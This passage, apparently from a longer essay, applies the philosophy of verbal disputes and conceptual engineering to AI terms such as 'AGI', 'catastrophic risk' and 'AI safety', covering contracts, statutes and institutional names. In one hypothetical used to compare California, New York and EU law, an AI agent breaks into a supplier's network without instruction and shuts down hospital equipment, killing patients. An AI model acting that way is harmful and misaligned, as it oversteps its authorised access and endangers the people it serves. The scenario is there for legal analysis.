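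Plunkett and Sundell can accept this because they distinguish the topic of a dispute from the moral views that lead people into it, and they allow that one exchange can express several disagreements. But Marques's point limits what winning a negotiation can achieve. If Tomas persuaded Leila to call the replacement of humanity a catastrophe, she might still see no reason to prevent it. He would gain something only if the word influenced her, or other people, more than his arguments had.

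### Two apples or three objects

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) raises a difficulty for attempts to identify what a dispute is about by clarifying its terms. Cohnitz adapts an example from Chalmers in which humans and Martians look at two apples on an otherwise bare table. Humans say there are two objects on the table, while Martians say there are three, because they count the two apples together as a further object.

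They could try to settle the dispute by saying that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But they might still disagree about whether the Martians' extra object really exists. Cohnitz suggests that humans and Martians may have different, unanalysable concepts of existence, and that each may be unable to acquire the other's. If so, they are still talking past each other, but no new term will help them notice. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. A shallow one would disappear if the parties distinguished meanings that they could all grasp, and he counts a dispute as merely verbal only if it results from a shallow disagreement.

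Cohnitz objects that Chalmers is too quick to treat a dispute as substantive when philosophers can't restate it because its terms are so basic. Such a dispute could be as empty as one about "fish". Two people who know everything about how an AI system works and still argue about whether it is conscious might be having a dispute of this kind. Chalmers would say that they probably share a concept and that one of them is wrong. Cohnitz admits that his definitions don't show which disputes are deep conceptual ones, and that we would need independent evidence.

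His argument also matters for the theory of negotiation, although he doesn't discuss it. People who keep arguing after explaining their terms may be doing so because they didn't understand each other's explanations, not because they are negotiating. The humans and Martians can hardly negotiate over which concept of existence to use if each side understands only its own.

### How to recognise a negotiation

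Three signs, taken together, are good evidence that people are negotiating over a word:

- they go on arguing after each has fully explained what they mean, even though they agree about the relevant facts;
- their reasons concern the effects of applying the word;
- something they care about follows from whether the word applies.

The literature supports the sign about persistence. According to *Contested metalinguistic negotiation* (2023), people can agree about all the relevant facts and still disagree about whether Buffalo is in the American Midwest or whether someone has been "canceled". Chao adds that negotiators carry on even when they both know that they mean different things. The sign about consequences comes from Plunkett and Sundell, who say that speakers will find such a dispute worth continuing if they can see that something substantive depends on how they use the word. The sign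 about reasons is an extrapolation from examples in these works, such as Oscar and Callie's, in which people want a word to apply because of how others will act if it does. Neither Chao nor Plunkett and Sundell offer it as a test.

No single sign is enough to identify a metalinguistic negotiation. Cohnitz's Martian example shows that a dispute can persist after explanation without being one. In Chalmers's example, the campers have money at stake because a prize pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. But they would be arguing about what "go round" means in the rules of the prize, which is a descriptive question.

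Ruth and Colin's original dispute shows none of the three signs of metalinguistic negotiation. Once they had explained what they meant by "misaligned", they would have had no reason to continue. If they then argued about how each use of the word would affect customers, their dispute would show all three signs.

### AGI "by reasonable standards"

Chen and colleagues concluded in their Nature essay that current language models are AGI "by reasonable standards". Anyone who calls a standard reasonable is recommending it, so the phrase suggests a negotiation over how to use the term "AGI".

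Part of their dispute with Quattrociocchi and colleagues would clearly survive full disclosure, since both sides have explained their standards and still disagree about whether a lack of lasting goals should count against a system. Their factual disagreement about how well the models cope with truly new problems would also survive, but that isn't a sign of metalinguistic negotiation.

The sign about reasons is harder to find. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on a norm of consistency, since they want us to judge machines as we judge one another. Quattrociocchi and colleagues seem to invoke a norm of reliability, that we should call a system generally intelligent only if we can count on it in situations that are new to it. Their appeal to the original meaning of "AGI" supports their side of a negotiation only if we have a reason to keep that meaning.

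None of these reasons is mainly about the effects of calling something an AGI. Benjamin Todd, by contrast, fears that using the term for the models of early 2026 would weaken his warning about true AGI, so he shows the sign about reasons more clearly than anyone in the Nature exchange. But Plunkett and Sundell allow negotiators to appeal to many kinds of norm, including norms about knowledge, so the writers in Nature may still be negotiating. A better version of the sign would include any reason for preferring one use of the word to another.

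Applying the word also has different consequences for different disputants. For Todd, it affects how seriously people prepare for what is coming. The consequences that matter to the authors in Nature are less clear. They may care mostly about how scientists understand intelligence, though both groups published their views where policymakers could read them. Their exchange is best understood as a factual dispute about how well the models generalise, combined with a negotiation over which abilities "AGI" should require.

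The norms of consistency and reliability don't have to conflict. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could admit that the models pass many of the tests we use to judge one another, and Chen and colleagues could admit that these tests are a poor guide to whether a model can run a six-month project. If they used a separate term for each standard, only the factual dispute might remain. But as long as each group wants newspapers and governments to use "AGI" in its own sense, they will also disagree about how the term should be used.

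In that case they should ask what readers will infer from the word. If most people who read that AGI has arrived conclude that AI can now do almost any job, then Chen and colleagues' use of the word will mislead them, even if it describes the systems fairly. That would be a good reason to avoid that use in a headline, but not in a seminar on the nature of intelligence. If readers conclude only that chatbots can now converse and solve problems about as well as an educated person, Todd has less reason to object. Researchers could find out by surveying people about what they would expect an AGI to be able to do.

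## Words fixed in contracts, laws and institutions

For almost seven years, money and rights depended on whether OpenAI had built what its contract with Microsoft called AGI. A survey of what newspaper readers expect an AGI to do wouldn't have established what the two companies had promised each other.

When a document attaches duties, money or powers to a word, people can ask three questions about it. If Ruth and Colin's company has promised not to ship a misaligned assistant, its lawyers may ask what "misaligned" means in that promise, which is a question of interpretation. When they negotiate the next contract, they can ask what the word should mean there, which is a question of drafting. If the company sets up a team to check its assistants, the managers have to decide whether to call it the alignment team, which is a question of naming. A good answer to one question may not help with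 another. If Colin finds a better definition of "misaligned", the company has a reason to change the next contract, but it still has to keep the promise it has already made.

### What is chicken?

Courts often have to settle disputes that Chalmers would call verbal. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales* (1960), a Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken from a seller in New York and received many old stewing hens. Both sides agreed about what had been delivered, but the buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. The seller argued that it meant any bird of that genus that met the contract's requirements for weight and quality.

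Judge Henry Friendly considered the negotiations, the poultry trade's usage, the government regulations mentioned in the contract, and the price, which was too low for the seller to have profited on young birds. He ruled for the seller because the buyer hadn't shown that the word had the narrower meaning. The dispute was verbal but not merely verbal, since one side had to bear the loss. It wasn't a metalinguistic negotiation either, because the judge had to find out what the parties' word meant, and neither side could win by showing that its definition would be better for the poultry trade.

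The same approach would apply to "AGI" in a contract. Hendrycks and colleagues may have devised the best scientific test of AGI, but it would help a court only if it were evidence of what the parties had agreed.

### What a declaration of AGI would have done

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter.

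According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's position was that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, so if the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the most valuable technology OpenAI had ever made. Fortune (2024) remarked that reaching AGI would change everything "to OpenAI's advantage".

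The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* criticises the provision as neither concrete nor easily observable. It objects, among other things, that nobody knows what "most people" means in a requirement to outperform most humans. But in the 2019 contract, "most" applies to the work, not the humans. The actual wording is similarly unclear about whether the system must outperform average workers or the best ones.

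"Most economically valuable work" is also unclear. Suppose a system outperformed people at 60% of the tasks that employers pay for, but those tasks earned only 40% of all wages. It would outperform people at most of the work if we count tasks, but not if we count wages. The Daily Star also asks whether anyone could measure this before companies used the system, or while legal and ethical concerns were slowing its use. A system might be better than any accountant at preparing accounts in a country where only a qualified person may sign them. A court would have to decide whether it "outperforms" accountants there, because better tests of the system wouldn't settle that question.

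### The hundred-billion-dollar test

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, made in 2023. According to the report, the agreement said that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison asks whether AGI now meant anything that could make $100 billion in profit.

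But the reported wording, "only when", makes the profit requirement a necessary condition for AGI, and there may be others. A club that admits people only when they are over 18 doesn't have to admit every adult. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older requirement that AGI outperform humans. On this reading, a chatbot that could earn $100 billion from advertising would not count as AGI if it was still worse than people at most valuable work.

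The profit test would also have been hard to apply. A system can have the *ability* to generate a profit before it generates one, so someone would have had to predict its earnings. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors, who would otherwise have risked losing their rights before they had received their full return, than as an account of intelligence. It would be absurd as the latter, since a system doesn't become more intelligent when its owner raises prices. The parties could have protected investors in the same way by writing that Microsoft's licence would continue until the investors had been paid, without mentioning AGI.

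### From a panel of experts to a date

In October 2025 the companies changed both who would decide and what would follow. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel agreed with OpenAI:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, apart from any payments still due;
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to selling access to its models through the Azure cloud service;
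- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030;
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

Microsoft therefore had much less to lose from a declaration than before. A panel would have been less tempted than OpenAI's board to find that AGI had arrived. The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts. They would still have had to apply the same vague definition and put aside whatever they usually meant by "AGI". Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, says AGI is generally defined as a system that equals or surpasses human cognitive ability. A system could meet that definition without being "highly autonomous", which the contract required.

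A term can be of little use to researchers and still work in a contract, provided the parties agree on who will apply it. Two people can bet on whether a film is "good" if they agree to accept a particular critic's verdict. The Decoder found it ironic that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and that his company then tied billions of dollars to it. But the panel would have decided whether the term applied, so the choice of experts might have mattered more than the definition.

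On 27 February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

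The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from its wording about technology progress that the clause is dead, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel, or any formal duty on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI. So when Greg Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft lost nothing. It would have lost nothing under the October 2025 terms either, because they required more than one executive's personal belief. But if OpenAI had formally declared under those terms that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, the expert panel would have had to decide whether a model with such mixed results on office work outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

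The companies' announcements suggest that their conflict was about money and rights, and that the definition of AGI mattered to them only because it affected these. They kept the definition in February, and in April they replaced the consequences attached to it with dates and a limit on payments. A fixed end date for the licence would not have resolved a disagreement that was mainly about what "AGI" ought to mean.

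### Three legal definitions

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI have to choose a definition before any dispute arises. California, New York and the European Union have chosen different ones.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

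- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different term, "critical harm". This meant "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to result from one of the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments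 replaced most of the text with California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of victims. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model.

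### One night in the hospitals

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to manage its computers. The agent breaks into a supplier's network without being told to, and shuts down equipment in several hospitals. Eight patients die, another 62 are seriously injured, and property damage comes to $200 million. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that the risk was foreseeable and that all three laws apply to the agent's developer, wherever the hospitals are.

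The agent has carried out an unsupervised cyberattack with 70 casualties, a kind of harm that California's definition covers. Under the bill that New York passed in 2025, the attack would not have been a critical harm, because it caused fewer than 100 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage. New York's final law does cover it, as California's does. European regulators would probably treat the possibility of such an attack as a systemic risk, since it threatens public health and the same model may run in thousands of other organisations.

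Small changes to the story produce different verdicts.

| What happens | California, and New York's final law | New York's 2025 bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone and harms 70 people in one night | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A criminal directs the agent throughout, and 10,000 people are harmed | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The agent acts alone in 30 unconnected incidents over a year, with four people harmed each time | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
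| The agent harms nobody physically, but pushes disabled patients to the back of waiting lists across Europe | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |

New York's first definition required more victims than California's but didn't require them to come from a single incident, so it wasn't simply narrower. If each of the 30 unconnected incidents has four victims, the total of 120 is enough for New York's 2025 bill, whereas California's definition would count each group of four separately.

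California's definition covers expert-level help with the four kinds of weapon even if a person is in charge, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If the criminal supervised the attack closely, it would fall outside the definition, however many people it harmed.

A developer may still have duties in cases that fall outside these definitions. California also requires developers to report any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might have to report the hospital attack even if only one person had been hurt. One death is also enough to trigger the EU's rules on reporting serious incidents. The thresholds have more effect on which dangers a developer must plan for.

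### What the thresholds value

In setting the threshold for a catastrophe at 51 casualties, the legislators had to decide how much harm justified special duties and how much work to impose on companies to prevent that harm. They could not have discovered the threshold by studying AI.

California's definition also counts a serious injury the same as a death. If the two thresholds mark equally serious harms, then 51 casualties are as bad as about $1 billion in damage, or roughly $20 million per person. On the same assumption, New York's 2025 figure was $10 million. The legislators may never have made this comparison, and probably wanted round numbers. But the thresholds have odd effects. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall just short of both California limits, while one that lightly damaged many expensive buildings could exceed the property limit.

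The requirement that the model act without supervision reflects a judgement about responsibility. People who think criminals should answer for what they do with a tool will be content to leave human-directed cyberattacks to the criminal law. Those who mainly want fewer people to be harmed will ask whether the developer could reasonably have prevented the attack, and will care less whether a person directed it.

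The European definition includes fundamental rights, so it treats widespread discrimination as a harm that developers of powerful models should help prevent. It also leaves much more to officials and courts, who must decide what counts as a "significant" impact. A company can check whether 51 people were hurt, but it may not know in advance what a regulator will find significant. But a vague definition is harder to evade and can cover harms that legislators did not foresee.

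The defined terms in these laws work like Chalmers's subscripts. If we called California's concept catastrophic1, New York's earlier one catastrophic2 and the European one catastrophic3, every duty in the laws would stay the same, and the three legislatures would still have required companies to guard against different things. Their differences are therefore about policy. The best evidence is that the verdicts in the table differ although everyone agrees about what the agent did.

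New York's change from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" was only a change of label, but the amendments also changed the policy. The 2025 bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies instead on published plans and incident reports, as California's does. For supporters of the original bill, the loss of that prohibition was more important than the new name or the number of casualties in the definition.

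The word "catastrophic" can still mislead people who haven't read the definitions. If a newspaper reports that California regulates catastrophic AI risk, a reader who has followed the debate about extinction might conclude that the state has a plan to prevent it. A developer could comply by publishing its plans for much smaller disasters, although an AI that evaded control and killed everyone would also exceed the threshold of 50 people.

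### From safety to security

No duties follow from an institution's name, so arguments about names look more likely to be merely verbal. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team to study the criminal use of AI, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

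Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Critics didn't believe that only the name was changing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He feared that no other public body would deal with the harms it would no longer cover.

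To see who was right, we can bar the words "safety" and "security" and ask what the institute was supposed to study before and after its name changed. At the launch in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. If bias was no longer within its scope in 2025, the government had changed its policy, and it could have done so without changing the name. The critics' complaint was therefore substantive, though the institute kept studying some social effects of AI, including how well AI can persuade people.

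The new name seems to have made little difference to the institute's work on the most extreme risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund worth about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The institute's work was therefore not limited to hackers and terrorists, even though the word "security" might suggest that it was.

The British government may have chosen the name partly with Washington in mind. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised excessive worry about safety. The timing is only weak evidence of a motive. But if the government wanted to keep the work on loss of control while making it easier to defend to American politicians, a new label was a sensible way to do it, and people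 who shared that aim had no reason to object to the word.

### Two names for one dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios reported that Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported only that Beijing valued Washington's use of it, which Beijing could do without adopting the term.

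The two names could reflect different plans. A dialogue about superintelligence might cover only the most capable future systems and the danger of losing control of them, while one about AI might also cover military drones, export controls on chips and the labelling of AI-generated videos. If American officials refused to discuss chips, arguing that chips had nothing to do with superintelligence, the difference in names would become a dispute over policy.

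But the public statements don't show that the governments wanted different things. Both accepted the talks and the channel for incidents, and neither seems to have insisted on its own name. On this evidence, they disagreed only about the name, if they disagreed at all. The agendas would be better evidence than the names. If both governments prepared for the same topics and sent officials with the same responsibilities, they would have differed only in how they described the talks to the public.

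Different descriptions can help governments agree. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members and demanded an apology. The American ambassador sent a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. China presented the letter to its public as an apology and released the crew, while American officials said it was not an apology. Both governments knew the letter's wording, and neither had to accept the other's description of it.

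That worked because the letter had served its purpose once the crew were free. A continuing dialogue is more likely to have problems if the two sides have different ideas of its scope. Suppose an AI agent that nobody would call superintelligent damaged a Chinese power station. Officials would need to know whether to use the new channel, and it would be better to settle that in writing beforehand than to infer it from the name of the talks.

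### The White House accord

Four days after the US government announced the dialogue, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding".

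The signatories may not need to define "super intelligence", because the accord's duties, as reported, don't depend on a company having built one. A company can appoint an auditor and set up a committee now, whatever its models can do.

It would be more useful to know what the companies mean by "control". An auditor who checked only that a company had written procedures and followed them might approve a company whose procedures covered everything except the main danger. An auditor who had to judge whether the company could reliably stop its most capable model would need access to the model and a standard of reliability. The reported outline doesn't specify which kind of check the auditors should make, or what a company has to do if its auditor finds the controls inadequate. It also isn't obvious what controls on superintelligence should mean for Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips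 to the other companies.

The signatures are weak evidence that the companies agree about policy. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for slower development, while Jensen Huang had promised more chips. Their companies could both sign a promise to have internal controls without agreeing on whether anyone should slow down. If the companies also expect the auditors to do different things, their agreement on controls is partly verbal.

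If the parties to a contract disagreed about what an auditor had to check, a judge like Friendly might have to decide what they had promised. Under the accord, nobody has that job unless the signatories give it to someone. A company that wanted others to rely on its signature could publish its auditor's instructions, including which findings would make the company delay a model.

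## Conceptual engineering and the meaning of AI safety

When California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk", they could decide which harms it covered, and courts would follow their definition. Nobody has that power over "AI safety" as the name of a research field. Some researchers use it for work on any harm that AI might do, and others mainly for work on catastrophes. Some philosophers think we should choose between such meanings deliberately instead of accepting whichever one we inherit, and they call this conceptual engineering.

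Herman Cappelen describes conceptual engineering in *Fixing Language* (2018) as "assessing and improving our representational devices", which include concepts and the words that express them. In their introduction to the volume by Burgess and colleagues, he and David Plunkett also include efforts to get people to adopt the improvements in the definition.

### From Carnap to Haslanger

The name "conceptual engineering" is recent, but philosophers have been doing it for a long time. In the 1940s Rudolf Carnap described replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. One of his examples was the concept of a fish. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which included whales, with a narrower one because the animals it covers have much more in common, so zoologists can make more general discoveries about them. Carnap thought a good replacement should be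 exact, fruitful, as simple as possible, and similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place in most cases.

An explication can be good for one purpose and bad for another. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "If the Moon is made of cheese, this AI system is safe" is true. Using "if" this way makes proofs much simpler, but it would be terrible in a safety report.

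Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, applied the same approach to politics. In what she calls ameliorative inquiry, she asks what we want a concept for and then redesigns it to serve those purposes. In 2000 she proposed that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society systematically subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that it takes as signs of a female role in reproduction. She wanted to draw attention to an injustice that the ordinary concept makes look natural, not to report what people have in mind when they say "woman". Her definition exposed the injustice, but in her chapter for Burgess and colleagues she concedes that it wrongly excluded some women, such as those whom others prevent from presenting as women.

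Haslanger also distinguishes the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. Suppose the handbook at Ruth and Colin's company defines a "safety bug" as any fault that could harm a customer, but the staff who sort bug reports use the label only for faults that could help someone build a weapon. A fault that leaks medical records then falls under their manifest concept but not their operative one. A manager who read only the handbook would think the company was handling such leaks as safety bugs.

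### What to do with a faulty word

Cappelen gives a general argument for conceptual engineering in the same volume. Any word could have had many slightly different meanings, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the one it ended up with were the best. Since our words affect how well we think, we should look for better meanings.

People who are unhappy with a concept have at least five options. Ruth and Colin's company, for example, could deal with the word "misaligned" in these ways:

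- Keep it. Engineers go on using the word as they like and explain themselves when necessary.
- Revise it. The company keeps the word but reserves it for systems with lasting goals of their own.
- Split it. Reports distinguish "misaligned behaviour" from "misaligned goals".
- Replace it. Engineers give each fault a severity score from 1 to 5 instead.
- Abandon it. Reports just describe what the assistant did.

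Splitting, as Chalmers does with subscripts, can put some people at a disadvantage, although it looks like the safest option because everyone can still say what they want to say. Cappelen points out that a word can have effects that don't depend on its meaning. He cites an estimate that the name "Coca-Cola" accounts for 80–90% of the company's value. Similarly, many same-sex couples would not have accepted a new word for a legal status with all the rights of marriage. If funders and ministers respond to the words "AI safety", researchers who have to call their work something else may lose money and influence even if everyone understands the new term.

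### Three ideas of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use conceptual engineering to decide what the field should include. They say they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake. The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, which projects get funded and which experts governments consult.

They compare three conceptions of AI safety:

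- On the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI.
- On the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- On the *Engineering Conception*, the field consists of work that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

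They suspect that the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept among AI safety researchers, but that the operative concept is often narrower. Wikipedia's article, for instance, says the field aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy fits the broad definition, but people often treat it as marginal.

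Most of the quoted evidence for a narrower operative concept comes from mission statements, introductions and definitions, which are still things people say about their field. Their decisions would be more revealing. Researchers could send grant-makers pairs of proposals that use the same methods but aim to prevent different harms, and see which ones the grant-makers accept as AI safety.

The Safety Conception is broad but excludes some ethical work on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research aimed at justice for people whom AI has already harmed, transparency for its own sake, or making good futures better. Whether a project belongs can also depend on what counts as a harm. Suppose a research group wants to prevent people from willingly leaving the world to excellent AI successors. Tomas, who thinks this would be a terrible loss, would count the project as AI safety. Leila, who thinks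 nothing bad would happen, could say only that the group believes it is preventing a harm. They could accept the same definition of the field and still disagree about whether the project deserves its funding.

### The argument, premise by premise

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety to serve two purposes. It should explain what makes the field's typical research programmes parts of one field, and it should help to reduce the harms AI causes. We can set out their argument like this:

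1. The best concept of AI safety is the one that best serves these two purposes.
2. The Safety Conception explains the unity of the field better than any alternative.
3. A research community reduces more harm if it judges projects and experts only by how much they help to reduce harm.
4. A community that adopted the Safety Conception would judge them in this way, and a community that adopted a narrower conception would not.
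5. Therefore, the Safety Conception is the best concept of AI safety.

The first premise is a choice of values. Someone could reject it because they think the field should make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, even if that means preventing less harm overall.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the second premise by pointing out how varied the field already is. Some researchers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and others write software that detects unusual inputs. Both groups aim to prevent harm. The Engineering Conception would exclude the work on power-seeking because it doesn't use engineers' methods. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude a lot of technical work on the ordinary harms of present systems. It would also hide connections between large and small harms. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making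 bombs because they learned from text containing such things.

This premise is partly empirical. If one technique prevents both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, that is a good reason to study them together. But a method for detecting whether an AI is hiding its goals may not help someone studying why a bank's software refuses loans to women. The premise also relies on a judgement about which projects are typical. Preventing catastrophes from AI is an aim too, and it could unite theorists with engineers who study today's models to learn how to control later ones. That aim leaves out work directed only at smaller harms, but defenders of the Catastrophic Conception would deny that such work is typical of the field.

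The third premise seems almost trivially true of grant-makers who can tell which projects are best, since they will choose ten projects from a long list at least as well as from part of it. When grant-makers can't tell, a restriction may protect them from their own mistakes, so whether the premise is true of real grant-makers is an empirical question.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and it is entirely empirical. The Safety Conception determines which projects belong to the field, but not how to rank them. A foundation could accept that research on bias is AI safety and never fund it, or it could fund whatever was fashionable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary communities and stipulate that the one with the Safety Conception ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. To show that adopting the concept would have this effect, they would need evidence about real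 funders, such as a foundation that changed what it funded after broadening its definition.

They also compare how much harm each AI safety community would prevent, although it would make more sense to compare the total harm prevented by all researchers. If AI safety researchers concentrated on catastrophes, other researchers could still work on bias and privacy, as many do now, so the total wouldn't necessarily fall.

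### The case for a separate field

The best reason to keep a separate field of catastrophic risk is that its successes are so hard to see. Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. One will stop a bank's AI from wrongly refusing 1,000 loans, and the other might slightly reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a reduction of one in a billion would save eight lives on average, and a reduction of one in a million would save 8,000, but nobody can tell these two reductions apart. A year later, the foundation could count the 1,000 loans, but all it could show for the other project is the absence of a catastrophe that probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway. Grant-makers who have to justify their decisions will be tempted to choose the bank project every time. Giving the field its own budget would protect projects like the second one from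 this temptation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still get priority if it deserved it. So the Safety Conception doesn't rule out giving catastrophes priority, but grant-makers might still fail to recognise when they deserve it, and that concern was the reason for a separate budget.

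The same uncertainty is also a reason to distrust a separate field. If nobody can measure its results, it could spend money for decades without preventing anything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems than on future ones. This point is somewhat weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, because people who worry about catastrophes can study some of the relevant abilities in an existing system.

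They also describe how the Catastrophic Conception could treat similar papers unfairly. Two papers could report similar experiments on present systems, but only one might claim that the results will help control more advanced AI. Only that paper would count as AI safety, so the field would favour authors who already shared its concerns. A separate field could reduce this problem by having its own reviewers judge whether a result was relevant, regardless of what the paper claimed.

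Their last worry is that companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. The Safety Conception gives companies a similar opportunity, because a company could spend most of its safety budget on stopping its chatbot from being rude and announce that it had doubled its investment in AI safety. Under either conception, companies could help by publishing how much they spend on each kind of harm.

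### A label, priorities or purposes?

We can find out what kind of dispute this is by barring the term "AI safety" and imagining a government choosing ten advisers on the harms of AI. If two officials agreed on all ten advisers and on everything they should do, but disagreed about whether to call the group the AI safety committee, their dispute would be about a label.

The officials might instead agree that the advisers should prevent as much harm as possible, but disagree about how many of the ten should be experts on catastrophe. This dispute about priorities could easily come from their different forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups were 20% and 0.12%. If a catastrophe killed eight billion people, these would imply 1.6 billion and 9.6 million expected deaths. Even the lower figure is large, so the officials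 would also need to know how far research could reduce the danger.

Finally, the officials might agree on every forecast but want the committee for different purposes, a disagreement that better forecasts wouldn't settle. One might want it to protect people from the injustices AI already causes, and the other might care most about future generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree with defenders of a separate field mostly about priorities and institutions. They say their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risks, whatever its name, so renaming it "AGI safety" wouldn't satisfy them. They also suspect that work on catastrophes won't reduce harm more effectively than other work, while many defenders of a separate field would expect the opposite. But some of those defenders may disagree about purposes too, because they think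 extinction would be much worse than the number of deaths alone would make it.

The label still matters, since it may affect who gets invited to advise a government. But accepting the Safety Conception wouldn't settle how to organise the research. Cancer specialists and heart specialists both do medical research but have separate conferences, journals and budgets. AI safety could likewise include work on every kind of harm and have a specialised branch for catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that work on social and catastrophic harms appear in the same venues and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. It would be better to judge these proposals separately. Researchers who study deception by AI could learn from work on misinformation with little downside, but merging two teams could leave the smaller one without its own budget.

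### Should we redesign "AGI" or drop it?

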